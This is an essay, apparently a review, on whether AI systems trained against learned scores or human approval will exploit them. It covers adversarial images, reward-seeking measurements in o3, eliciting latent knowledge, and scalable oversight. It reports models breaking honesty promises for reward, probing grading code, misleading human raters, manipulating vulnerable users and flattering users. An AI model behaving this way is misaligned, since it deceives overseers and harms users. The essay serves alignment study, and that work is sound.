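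This makes Turner's position easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how hard the agent in the middle can search. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, and adopts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. It stops when it can't find an improvement. Turner called the sketch preliminary, but the agent does revise its plan to raise a score, which is the number of diamonds it predicts.

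In the earlier example, one plan in 10,000 was flawed, and an agent that compared 10,000 plans had a 63% chance of choosing a flawed one. Turner's program would consider that many plans in 2,000 rounds, if each change counts as an independent draw. Suppose the agent, by choosing what to think about, avoids 99% of the flawed plans it would otherwise have considered. Its risk after 2,000 rounds falls to about 1%, and it can search a hundred times longer, for 200,000 rounds, before the risk reaches 63% again. To keep the risk low as it considers more plans, the agent has to keep getting better at avoiding flawed ones.

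Turner expected that it would. He imagined Soares objecting that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the problem back. He replied that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smarter" in a way that makes it deceive itself, since it would then make fewer diamonds. That is a reasonable answer for errors the agent would recognize, but an agent that had learned to value quartz instead wouldn't see that as an error.

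### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

As long as the mother's ratings are accurate, both children study, and she can't tell from their behavior which one she has. Turner mentioned one difference that might show. A grader optimizer would badly want someone to hand it the highest-rated plan, while an agent with values might be curious about that plan but wouldn't particularly want to carry it out. Another way to tell the two apart is to change what an agent believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes.

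Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with language models. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Simply describing the grader's preferences in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, and the same reasoning would let evaluation-child pass for value-child.

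They instead changed the models' beliefs through training:

1. Choose a matter of style with no right answer, such as whether a program should build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions. Have it write about as many in which users prefer loops.
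3. Train one copy of the model under study on all these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies coding tasks, and record the rate R at which each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two rates:

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

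A positive gap means the model follows the grader's wishes over the other party's. The documents must give the two parties opposing wishes because a model might otherwise infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership endorsed European law, and wrote comprehensions.

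To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then examined versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so in about 300 runs per case.

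| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would earn reward, and usually broke it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made the models more honest whichever party was supposed to want honesty, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either rate alone. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. These versions shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

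Turner had told Shah that developers would "thankfully" not get grader optimizers. These results count against that prediction, at least for models that get a lot of reinforcement training and no safety training, but they don't show that o3 became a full grader optimizer. Writing loops because the grader favors them is much less extreme than searching for inputs that fool the grader, and a desire for reward may be only one of the model's values. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

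Some of the models' other behavior is closer to evaluation-child's study of his mother. The o3 versions opened the grading program or ran searches aimed at it in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers pushed that activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The same intervention should make little difference to the work of a model whose only goal is the task.

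## What the most face-like image looks like

Soares assumes that the most face-like image doesn't look human, but few of the people who argued about his remark had seen such an image. One participant wrote that the top-scoring faces of adversarial networks look like horrible monstrosities. When somebody asked which faces those were, the participant said they had assumed Soares meant whatever most activates a face detector, and conceded that "maybe we don't know what that is".

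The "most face-like" image could mean the one that is most probable under a generator, or the one that gets the highest score from a discriminator, a classifier, a brain cell or a panel of people. Researchers have looked for most of these images, usually for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

### The middle of a generator's inputs

The commenter who found Soares's phrase confused had tested one reading of it with StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN. This generator starts from 512 random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The commenter set them all to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary human face.

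The most probable list is nevertheless extremely untypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you flip it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but you will never see it, because there are vastly more sequences with about 60 heads. The same thing happens with the generator's inputs. The probability density of a list z is

p(z) ∝ exp(−|z|²/2), where |z|² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₅₁₂²

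The square of each number averages 1, so |z|² averages 512, and a typical list lies about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the center. Few lists are more than 2 units nearer or farther than that. The density at the center is about 10^111 times the density at a typical point, but there is so little volume near the center that the chance of drawing a list within half the typical distance of it is below 1 in 10^70.

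The network was therefore never trained on inputs near this point, so the normal face it produced there is mildly impressive. But the test doesn't answer Soares, because it didn't score images for face-likeness. The most probable inputs may not even produce the most probable image, since the network may turn a large region of inputs into nearly identical pictures and a small region into very different ones. The commenter said the method would work for diffusion models too, but showed only the StyleGAN2 picture.

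### The most probable image

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images that diffusion models consider most probable. They derived an equation that starts from a partly noisy image and leads to the single most probable finished version of it. Solving the equation is far too expensive for large images, and the smooth path it describes may not exist, so they used a shortcut:

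1. Choose a noise level at which to switch methods.
2. Run the ordinary sampler from pure noise down to that level.
3. From there on, keep making the sampler's uphill moves toward more probable images, but stop adding fresh noise.

Without the random jolts, the image drifts toward a peak in probability. This shortcut is exact only for normally distributed data, so it may miss the true peak for photographs, but it still gets much higher than ordinary sampling. On a standard collection of small pictures, Karczewski and colleagues compared the shortcut's results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the samples was more probable than the shortcut's results.

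They then tried models of larger images, including one trained on the Flickr portraits that StyleGAN's developers had collected. Switching early, while the image was still mostly noise, tended to give blank pictures. Switching midway gave cartoons, even though the training collections contained none, and switching late gave blurry photographs.

In another experiment, they blurred each of 192 real portraits by different amounts. Blurring always made a portrait more probable according to the model, and more blur raised the probability further. Across all 1,344 versions, the model's estimate had a 97% correlation with how little information the picture contained, measured by compressed file size.

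A possible explanation is that the strands in curly hair can be arranged in an enormous number of about equally good ways, so each arrangement gets only a small share of the probability. A smooth brown patch has far fewer variations, so it can be more probable than any one arrangement of strands, even though nearly every photograph of curly hair shows strands. Fine detail here corresponds to the tails in the coin example.

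These results give Soares some support, since the same model that produces realistic samples gives unrealistic pictures when a program searches for the most probable images. But those pictures are blurry portraits, which are hardly monstrosities. The result also doesn't have to come from a mistake in the model, because probability doesn't measure how much an image looks like a face. Karczewski and colleagues mention earlier work in which inserting a gray patch into an image made it more probable under a related kind of generator, although a gray patch doesn't make a portrait more like a face.

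### What a discriminator would pick

Several people in the 2022 discussion thought Soares meant the image that a discriminator scores highest. The formula for the best possible discriminator shows which image that would be. It comes from the part of the two networks' game that depends on the output D for one image x:

p_data(x) · log D + p_g(x) · log(1 − D)

The discriminator does best where the slope of this expression is zero:

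p_data(x)/D − p_g(x)/(1 − D) = 0, which gives D = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_data(x) gives D = 1 / (1 + p_g(x)/p_data(x)). The top score therefore goes to the image with the highest ratio of p_data to p_g, which is the kind of image the generator most underproduces.

Suppose that 1% of the photographs show someone in a cap with readable lettering, but the generator is bad at letters and makes such a picture only once in 10,000 attempts. A perfect discriminator gives these pictures 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001), or about 0.99. A plain portrait that is equally common among photographs and fakes gets 0.5, although it is at least as good an example of a face. If the generator learned to draw letters, the cap pictures would lose their advantage, and some other weakness of the generator would determine which picture scored highest. If the generator were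 perfect, every picture would score 0.5.

The formula also doesn't determine the discriminator's output for images that are neither photographs nor plausible fakes, because both probabilities are zero. The discriminator is never trained on such images, so its output for them could be anything. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels are of this kind, so a search over all of them would probably end at one that gets a high output by accident.

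One participant predicted an image at least as weird as those of DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in a picture. The participant hadn't tested this prediction, and nobody else in the discussion reported doing so. Jenner and Treutlein say the highest-scoring image is not a face. That seems likely for an unrestricted search, but the derivation doesn't prove it. If the search covered only images that the generator can produce, the highest-scoring one might well be a good portrait.

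### Searching over pixels

There is much more evidence about ordinary classifiers and the units inside them. In 2012 a team led by Quoc Le at Google and Stanford trained a large network on 10 million unlabeled stills from YouTube videos. One of its units responded strongly to faces. The team searched numerically for the image that would activate this unit most and got a ghostly but recognizable face.

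Three years later, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune got a very different result from networks that classify photographs of objects. They evolved images to raise the networks' confidence, and ended up with images that looked like TV static or abstract patterns, which the networks labeled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The two experiments differ in the network, the training, the search and the subject (objects such as cheetahs rather than faces), so they don't show which difference explains the results.

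A search over pixels may go wrong so easily because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a recognizer's score. A color image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1% of its range, in the right direction, raises the score by 0.000005. Changing them all this way would be too faint for anyone to notice. But if the effects add up, the score rises by about 0.75, which could take an image from near the bottom of a 0-to-1 scale to near the top.

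In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) saw this with CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers. The lists for a matching image and caption point in similar directions, so an image's score is the cosine of the angle between its list and the caption's. When Fort and Whitaker adjusted pixels directly to raise the score, they got noise-like patterns that CLIP scored as almost perfect matches for the caption. They add that larger networks remain vulnerable to such patterns and that no solution had yet emerged at scale.

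### Getting natural images out of a recognizer

They then changed how the search describes an image. Instead of adjusting pixels one at a time, the program adjusts 224 grids at once, from a single block of color up to a full-size picture:

image = ½ + ½ · tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄)

Here P₁ is one color for the whole image, P₂ is a two-by-two grid of blocks, and so on. The program stretches every grid to full size and adds them together, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid brightness range. At each step, the program makes 32 versions of the picture, each randomly shifted and with added noise. It then adjusts the grids to raise the scores of all these versions, averaged over three CLIP networks.

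After 100 steps, this gave natural-looking pictures of volcanoes in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night. Using the shifts, the noise and the extra networks without the grids gave images that had some structure but weren't coherent.

Grace's defender argued that a recognizer learns too little about images to generate good ones. Fort and Whitaker give good reason to doubt this, since they made their images without a generator. They also rebuilt pictures from CLIP's lists of 512 numbers, about 1/300 the size of the original image, and recovered the main contents and much of the style.

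It is less clear that Fort and Whitaker found the *most* volcano-like image, since a search of 100 steps can't show where 100,000 steps would lead. The full-size grid can represent any picture by itself, so the search can still reach the noise patterns, although the coarser grids make this harder. A change to a coarse grid moves thousands of pixels together, so the tiny pushes that would build up a noise pattern largely cancel out, while pushes in the same direction over a wide area add up. This plausibly explains why the method works, though Fort and Whitaker say a complete theory is lacking.

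The search also tends to spell out the caption instead of drawing the scene, because CLIP gives a high score to a picture with the right words written in it. To prevent this, they subtracted from the score a fraction of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". People can fix a flaw like this once they have seen it. Written words are a more interesting failure than static because they look realistic and a person can see why they score well.

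The evidence is mostly example images, and there was no test on faces. Quality varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason.

Another approach leaves the search alone and changes the training. In adversarial training, a program looks for the small change to each training image that does most to mislead the classifier, and the classifier then learns to give the right answer anyway:

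min over the weights: E[ max over small changes δ: error(x + δ, correct label) ]

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single classifier trained this way can generate images. They started from a rough, blurry image, adjusted its pixels to raise the score for a category, and got recognizable pictures of that category. Because of this training, the faint changes in the earlier calculation barely raise the score, so the search has to make changes that people can see.

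This is probably the most encouraging result for Grace's side, since better training fixed the problem even though the search wasn't restricted to realistic images. But the training protects only against small changes to images whose correct labels people know, so it doesn't guarantee anything about pictures far from all the training images. The classifier's best images were also recognizable but not flawless.

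### Images that excite face cells

Some cells in a monkey's visual cortex fire more for faces than for other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked whether these cells respond to faces as such or to visual features that faces happen to have. They measured how selective each cell is with an index:

index = (response to faces − response to objects) / (response to faces + response to objects)

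A cell's response is its average firing rate minus its background rate. An index of 0.5 means the cell responds three times as strongly to faces as to non-faces. Cells above 0.5 in one region of the cortex counted as face neurons.

A program called XDream searches for the image that makes a cell in a monkey's brain respond most strongly. A generator makes a batch of images, starting with noise, and electrodes record the cell's response to each one. The program keeps the images that got the strongest responses, varies them and shows the monkey the next batch. The generator isn't limited to faces or to realistic objects.

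In one face neuron, photographs of human faces raised the firing rate by an average of 26 spikes per second and monkey faces by 18. Objects lowered it slightly. The images evolved for that cell raised it by 64. Across all the face neurons, though, the evolved images were about as effective as faces.

Bardon and colleagues then showed people online 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for other neurons, along with ordinary pictures. For comparison, they included faces redrawn by XDream's generator, since it can't produce photographic quality.

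| Images | Viewers who said there was a face | Average face-likeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

Most people recognized the faces that the generator redrew, so the search could have produced recognizable faces too, but it produced other images. When viewers had to describe an image evolved for a face neuron in one word, 14% wrote "monkey", the most common answer, and 4% wrote "face". When asked to click on the mouth, they agreed much less on its location than they did for real faces.

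Face neurons tended to fire more for ordinary pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. This held even among pictures of objects. Someone who had tested the cells only on ordinary pictures would have concluded that they roughly measured face-likeness, and would not have expected what the search found.

Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to what Soares described, because it concerns faces, uses an actual search and includes people's ratings of the result. But the cells belonged to monkeys and the viewers were human, and a monkey might see a face where we don't. Bardon and colleagues also point out that single cells may respond to features while groups of cells represent faces as a category. A monkey presumably doesn't recognize a face using one neuron, and an image that strongly activates one cell may not activate hundreds of others.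 The experiment therefore supports Soares's claim about a single component of a recognizer, but doesn't show whether the claim holds for the whole recognizer.

### Faces that people rate highest

People's judgments are another possible score. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports just over a million ratings of 1,004 faces generated by StyleGAN2. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes, such as how old, happy, smart or trustworthy the person looked. These ratings record first impressions, which aren't necessarily accurate.

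Peterson and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of 512 numbers, the list from which StyleGAN2 sets a face's style, to the average ratings:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

To make a face look more trustworthy, a program adds a multiple β of the trustworthiness weights to the list of numbers that represents the face, and the generator draws the result. A larger β always gives a higher predicted rating, so "the most trustworthy face" is undefined until someone sets a limit on β.

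In 20 experiments, about 1,000 new viewers rated faces set at the average for an attribute or half a standard deviation above or below it. Ratings shifted in the intended direction in nearly every case, but the experiments tested only small changes. If ratings follow a bell curve, about three in ten ordinary faces already score higher than the top setting.

The evidence for stronger pushes is a set of example pictures. Some faces became fatter or thinner than any in the collection and still looked real, while very happy ones looked like caricatures. Pushing toward "smart" could add glasses. None of these faces is monstrous, but the setup made monstrous results less likely. The generator had learned only faces, and each search started from a good one. Peterson and colleagues had also used a setting that sacrifices variety for quality, then manually removed images with distorted faces, stray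 hands or blotches of color.

Face-likeness was not one of the 34 attributes, so nobody has used this method to push a generator toward what people rate as most face-like. The closest attribute was how typical a face looks, which was among the three that the formula predicted worst. It's also hard to say what ratings of face-likeness would measure when nearly all the pictures are faces.

### How far Soares's claim holds

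Soares's claim is too strong if it covers every network that can recognize a face. It holds for the single cells in monkeys and, based on results with objects, very probably for ordinary classifiers when the search covers all possible pixels. The unit that Le's team studied is an exception. The claim is also doubtful for adversarially trained classifiers, though somebody would have to repeat the experiment with faces to be sure.

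The range of images matters as much as the score. A search that stays close to good portraits, inside a generator that can draw nothing else, gives caricatures at worst. A generator alone isn't enough, because XDream's could draw many other things and its search reached them. Neither case carries over directly to a powerful agent, which chooses plans rather than pixels and is limited to those it can think of and carry out. Whether the range of plans is more like a face generator or the set of all possible images depends on the agent, and it probably widens as the agent gets more capable.

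*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that ordinary tests may not be enough to tell developers in advance which recognizers will fail under a search. The researchers compared six networks with the same basic design but trained on different tasks or images. In all, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and each network had to predict the order.

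The six networks did about equally well on random computer-generated faces seen from the front. Guo and colleagues then used a program to design pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed as much as possible. All six fell further short of the best possible score on these pairs than on the random faces, and two did significantly worse than the other four. Those two had trained only on computer-generated faces. Similar networks trained on real photographs did better, even though the test faces were computer-generated.

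This experiment measured how alike two faces look rather than how face-like each one is, and the program searched for disagreement rather than high scores. Random faces were sometimes informative too, and with more realistic ones, one network clearly beat the rest. But the main finding fits the pattern in the monkey cells. Recognizers that match people's judgments about equally well on ordinary faces can still differ a good deal on faces found by a search. A developer who wants to know how a learned score behaves under a search has to run the search and have someone who can judge the results.

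| What "most face-like" might mean | How to find the image | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable inputs to a generator | Set all 512 inputs of StyleGAN2-ADA to zero | An ordinary face |
| Most probable image in a diffusion model | Stop adding noise partway through sampling, which gets near the peak | Blank, cartoonish or blurry, depending on when the noise stops |
| Highest discriminator output | Search over images | Unknown; in theory, whatever the generator most underproduces |
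| Strongest response of a face unit in a network trained without labels | Numerical search over pixels | A ghostly face |
| Highest score from an ordinary classifier | Evolve images or adjust pixels | Static or abstract patterns (tested on objects) |
| Highest CLIP score, with a search at many resolutions | Adjust 224 grids at once for 100 steps | Natural-looking scenes, sometimes with the caption written in (no test on faces) |
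| Highest score from a classifier trained to resist small changes | Adjust pixels | Recognizable objects (tested on object categories) |
| Strongest response of a monkey's face neuron | Evolve images with a generator while recording the cell | Something in which 19% of viewers see a face |
| Highest predicted human rating for a trait such as happiness | Push a generated face along the learned weights | A realistic face at first, then a caricature; there is no maximum |

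## Whether people can judge futures as well as faces

The experiments on face-like images relied on people being able to tell whether a picture showed a face. Fernandez and Erdil agreed in their conversation that people do this almost without error, but that nobody can judge plans or futures nearly as well. A plan can fail even if it looks successful to everyone who checks it. If developers train a network on people's judgments of plans, it will learn what looks good to people, and an agent that tries to satisfy the network will learn to make things look good.

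So far, the danger has been that a learned score departs from human judgment in unusual cases. But if people misjudge futures, the score could match their judgment perfectly and still be wrong, and more judgments from the same people wouldn't help.

One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that people aren't perfect at recognizing faces either, and thought it more relevant that people agree about faces much more than about which worlds are good. Another noted that people also couldn't recognize a nanofactory that is safe to use. They lack the factual knowledge to do so, and would still lack it if everyone had the same values.

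Fernandez suggested training a network to give a high score only to worlds that people confidently judge to be good, and a low score to any world they are unsure or disagree about. Erdil answered that a person might need a very long time to judge a single world. Describing that world as the actual one with a single change doesn't help much, because one change can have many consequences. He added that an AI system could propose worlds that people would judge confidently but wrongly. Fernandez accepted this, and concluded that Grace's argument had moved the problem from the complexity of human values to finding out what an AI system knows about its own plans.

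### A diamond that seems to be safe

The standard example of such a mistake comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well, so an AI system does it for them:

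1. A network predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions.
2. People watch predicted videos and say whether the diamond looks safe.
3. Another network learns to predict their verdicts.
4. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a good verdict, and carries it out.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. The search might find a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Both networks' predictions are still correct, because the camera shows what the first network predicted and people approve of the video, as the second predicted.

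Whether a diamond is in a room is a simple fact, and people can care about it without a theory of human values. The example therefore supports Turner's view that a scheme like this can fail no matter how simple the goal is.

Adding more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, may not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues favored many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also thought it needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* argues more generally that if an agent is smart and farsighted but can't see the whole world at once, a reward based only on what it sees at the moment may be unable to specify what people want.

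The commenter with the essay example said that when evaluators ask an AI system for something really difficult, they would need to make it at least as hard for the system to trick them with a Potemkin village (a row of false fronts put up to impress a visitor) as to do what they asked.

Suppose a system's real attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, and inspectors approve every success, reject every failure, and catch 60% of false fronts. The inspectors then approve 40% of false fronts, so training on approval favors false fronts over real attempts, even though the inspectors catch most of them. If the inspectors improve and catch 80%, they approve only 20% of false fronts, and training favors real attempts. But on a harder task, where real attempts succeed only 10% of the time, training favors false fronts again, so the inspectors have to get better as the tasks get harder.

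Grace's defender asked why an AI system would build false fronts unless it was already deceptive, and proposed testing systems in simulations to rule that out. But the system in this example could build them without intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever people approve. Simulations would help, since developers can inspect anything inside one, including the back of a false front, but developers would still have to know what to look for.

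### What one mistake can cost

Erdil had also worried about rare mistakes with catastrophic consequences. He guessed that one or two of every million pictures from thispersondoesnotexist.com would look very unrealistic, and pointed out that face generators are good partly because people repeatedly saw such mistakes and fixed them.

The average harm from errors is the error rate multiplied by the average harm per error, so a low error rate keeps it low only if the harm per error is also limited. Suppose a good picture and a good decision are each worth 1, and one picture or decision in a million is bad. If a bad picture is worth −1, the average picture is worth 0.999998. If a bad decision is worth −10 billion, the average decision is worth about −9,999. To reduce the average harm to 0.01 per decision, the error rate would have to be one in a trillion. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate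 is that low would take about three trillion random tests with no errors.

Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, described the opposite situation, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that actually come up. When circumstances change, it may do badly for a while, but they can retrain it before the losses add up. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, below a constant multiple of

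ρ · k · √T

If a decision can cost at most $1 and retraining lags by ten decisions, the limit comes to $10,000 over a million decisions (taking the constant as 1), or 1% of the $1 million at stake. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.1% of the amount at stake. But if one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the whole amount at stake and the limit is meaningless. The limit has been proved only for certain simple learning problems. Christiano expected something similar for neural networks, but on informal grounds.

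All this assumes that the developers train on the right objective. Retraining corrects a mistake only if somebody notices it, and a fake diamond that fools everyone goes into the training data as a success. Christiano acknowledged that even when each decision is small, the situation may deteriorate in many small steps if people can't understand what AI systems are doing. Low stakes therefore address Erdil's worry about rare disasters but not his worry about evaluators. A later commenter on Christiano's post thought existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. Whether that is right depends on how well people can judge ordinary outputs, which researchers have since tested.

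### Real faces and generated ones

People do badly at telling photographs of faces from fakes. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*, showed 315 people 128 faces each, drawn from 400 photographs and 400 pictures made by StyleGAN2. The viewers were right 48% of the time, which is about chance. A second group, of 219 people, learned what flaws to look for and heard after each face whether they had been right, but reached only 59%. A third group rated how trustworthy the faces looked from 1 to 7, and the fakes averaged 4.82, compared with 4.48 for the real faces.

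Katie Gray and colleagues tested how well people with exceptional memories for faces and ordinary viewers could spot fakes in *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces* (2025). In one experiment, those with exceptional memories spotted 41% of the fakes and ordinary viewers 31%. About five minutes of training in typical flaws raised these figures, but only to 64% and 51%.

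These results don't refute the claim that people are excellent judges of faces. The viewers had to judge where the picture came from, not whether it showed a face. A good fake does show a face, and it may contain no evidence of its origin.

That makes the studies more relevant to plans than to faces. Whether a video shows a real diamond depends on how the video was made, while a picture's content alone determines whether it shows a face. The studies also suggest that a system can fool human judges without training on their judgments. StyleGAN2 was trained against another network, without people telling it which of its pictures were convincing.

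### Outputs trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They used programming problems and questions about long passages of text, because researchers can check the answers to both. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of the model's outputs, some from before this training and some from after.

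After the training, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model got better at defending wrong answers, for instance by selecting or inventing evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

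The time limits matter because a person with a whole day would surely catch more of these errors. But a few minutes for a short program may be more generous, relative to the task, than any amount of time people could spend on a plan for an economy. The experiment also shows that nobody has to intend the deception, because the researchers rewarded approval and misleading outputs were one way to get it.

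An evaluator who is reliable on average can still have weaknesses that training exploits. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behavior. Vulnerable real users may be harder to identify than simulated ones, so the 2% figure may not apply to them.

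OpenAI had a milder case with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update's training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good. People noticed the flattery soon after the release, and OpenAI could undo it, so this was a low-stakes error in Christiano's sense.

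### Checking a plan and making one

The usual reply is that people can recognize many things they couldn't produce. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, for example, even one they couldn't have solved. *Is checking that a state of the world is not dystopian easier than constructing one?* describes a hypothetical beginner's program for aligning an AI system. The program starts from a random state of the world, tests whether it is a dystopia and, if so, improves it slightly. Every part of this program is simple except the test.

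A sudoku is easy to check because everything that matters is on the page, so it makes no difference who filled it in or why. With the vault, the checkers see only a video, while the system that chose the video could use the whole building. In both cases, checking is probably easier than making if the checkers can look at everything. For most plans they can't, and for plans about the distant future there is nothing to look at yet.

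Grace's defender had a better argument, which was that a superintelligent system must have a good model of the world, so it makes no sense to assume the model is too poor to help evaluate plans. In the vault, the network that predicts the video presumably accounts for the tampering, since it couldn't otherwise predict what the camera will show. So people could ask it whether the diamond is really there.

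Christiano and colleagues considered the simplest way to do this, which is to add a question-answering part, called a reporter, to the network. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers, in the hope that it would also answer honestly in harder cases. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the network has inferred about the room into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical in simple cases, but when the camera shows a false picture, only the first reporter reveals that the picture is false.

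If people make any mistakes, training favors the wrong reporter, the one that imitates them. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 1% wrong. The translator disagrees with 100 of the labels, while the imitator agrees with them all. Erdil raised the same concern and added that simulating a person may be easier than solving a hard problem in the world.

There is some evidence that researchers can recover information a network has computed without relying on its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple formulas fitted to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the accuracy lost when a model switched to giving wrong answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the formula. The second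 figure is especially encouraging because people would need answers to questions harder than those they can check. But the researchers installed the errors themselves and knew the right answers, so they could tell when their method worked.

Another idea is to check whether the camera shows a diamond for the usual reason, which is that a diamond is there. One critic objected that the important cases involve doing things in new ways. The first drug to cure a cancer can't work for the usual reason, though there may still be a usual reason why a patient looks healthy. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a worse possibility. A network might predict the sensor readings accurately but have no way to distinguish real smiling people from tampered sensors, so it couldn't report which one produced the readings.

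### Evaluators with AI assistants

Developers can give evaluators AI assistants instead of reading a network's internal activity. In Christiano's simplified account of how this could work, supervisor systems judge a random sample of another system's decisions. The process succeeds if any action that the judged system knows people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low reward. Christiano saw two main ways this could fail. The judgments may not be good enough, or the system may behave well only so that it can pursue other goals later. The second failure reflects the old distinction between knowing human values and caring about them.

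Debate is one form of assistance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is the opposite of what happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. An important difference is that each debater had an opponent with a reason to expose its errors.

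The judges could also rely on the confirmed quotations. Debaters arguing about whether a new kind of society would be good have no such text to quote, and both might leave out the same important fact.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one. They set the gap at 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the stronger player is expected to win about ten games in eleven. Oversight succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in debates, but only 10% when the weaker system had to find a flaw that the stronger one had hidden in a program. The estimates fell further as the gap widened. These games had definite winners, so they measure how well an overseer can find the truth when there is an agreed answer, not how well it could judge a future that people disagree about.

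## What happens when learned human preferences are maximized

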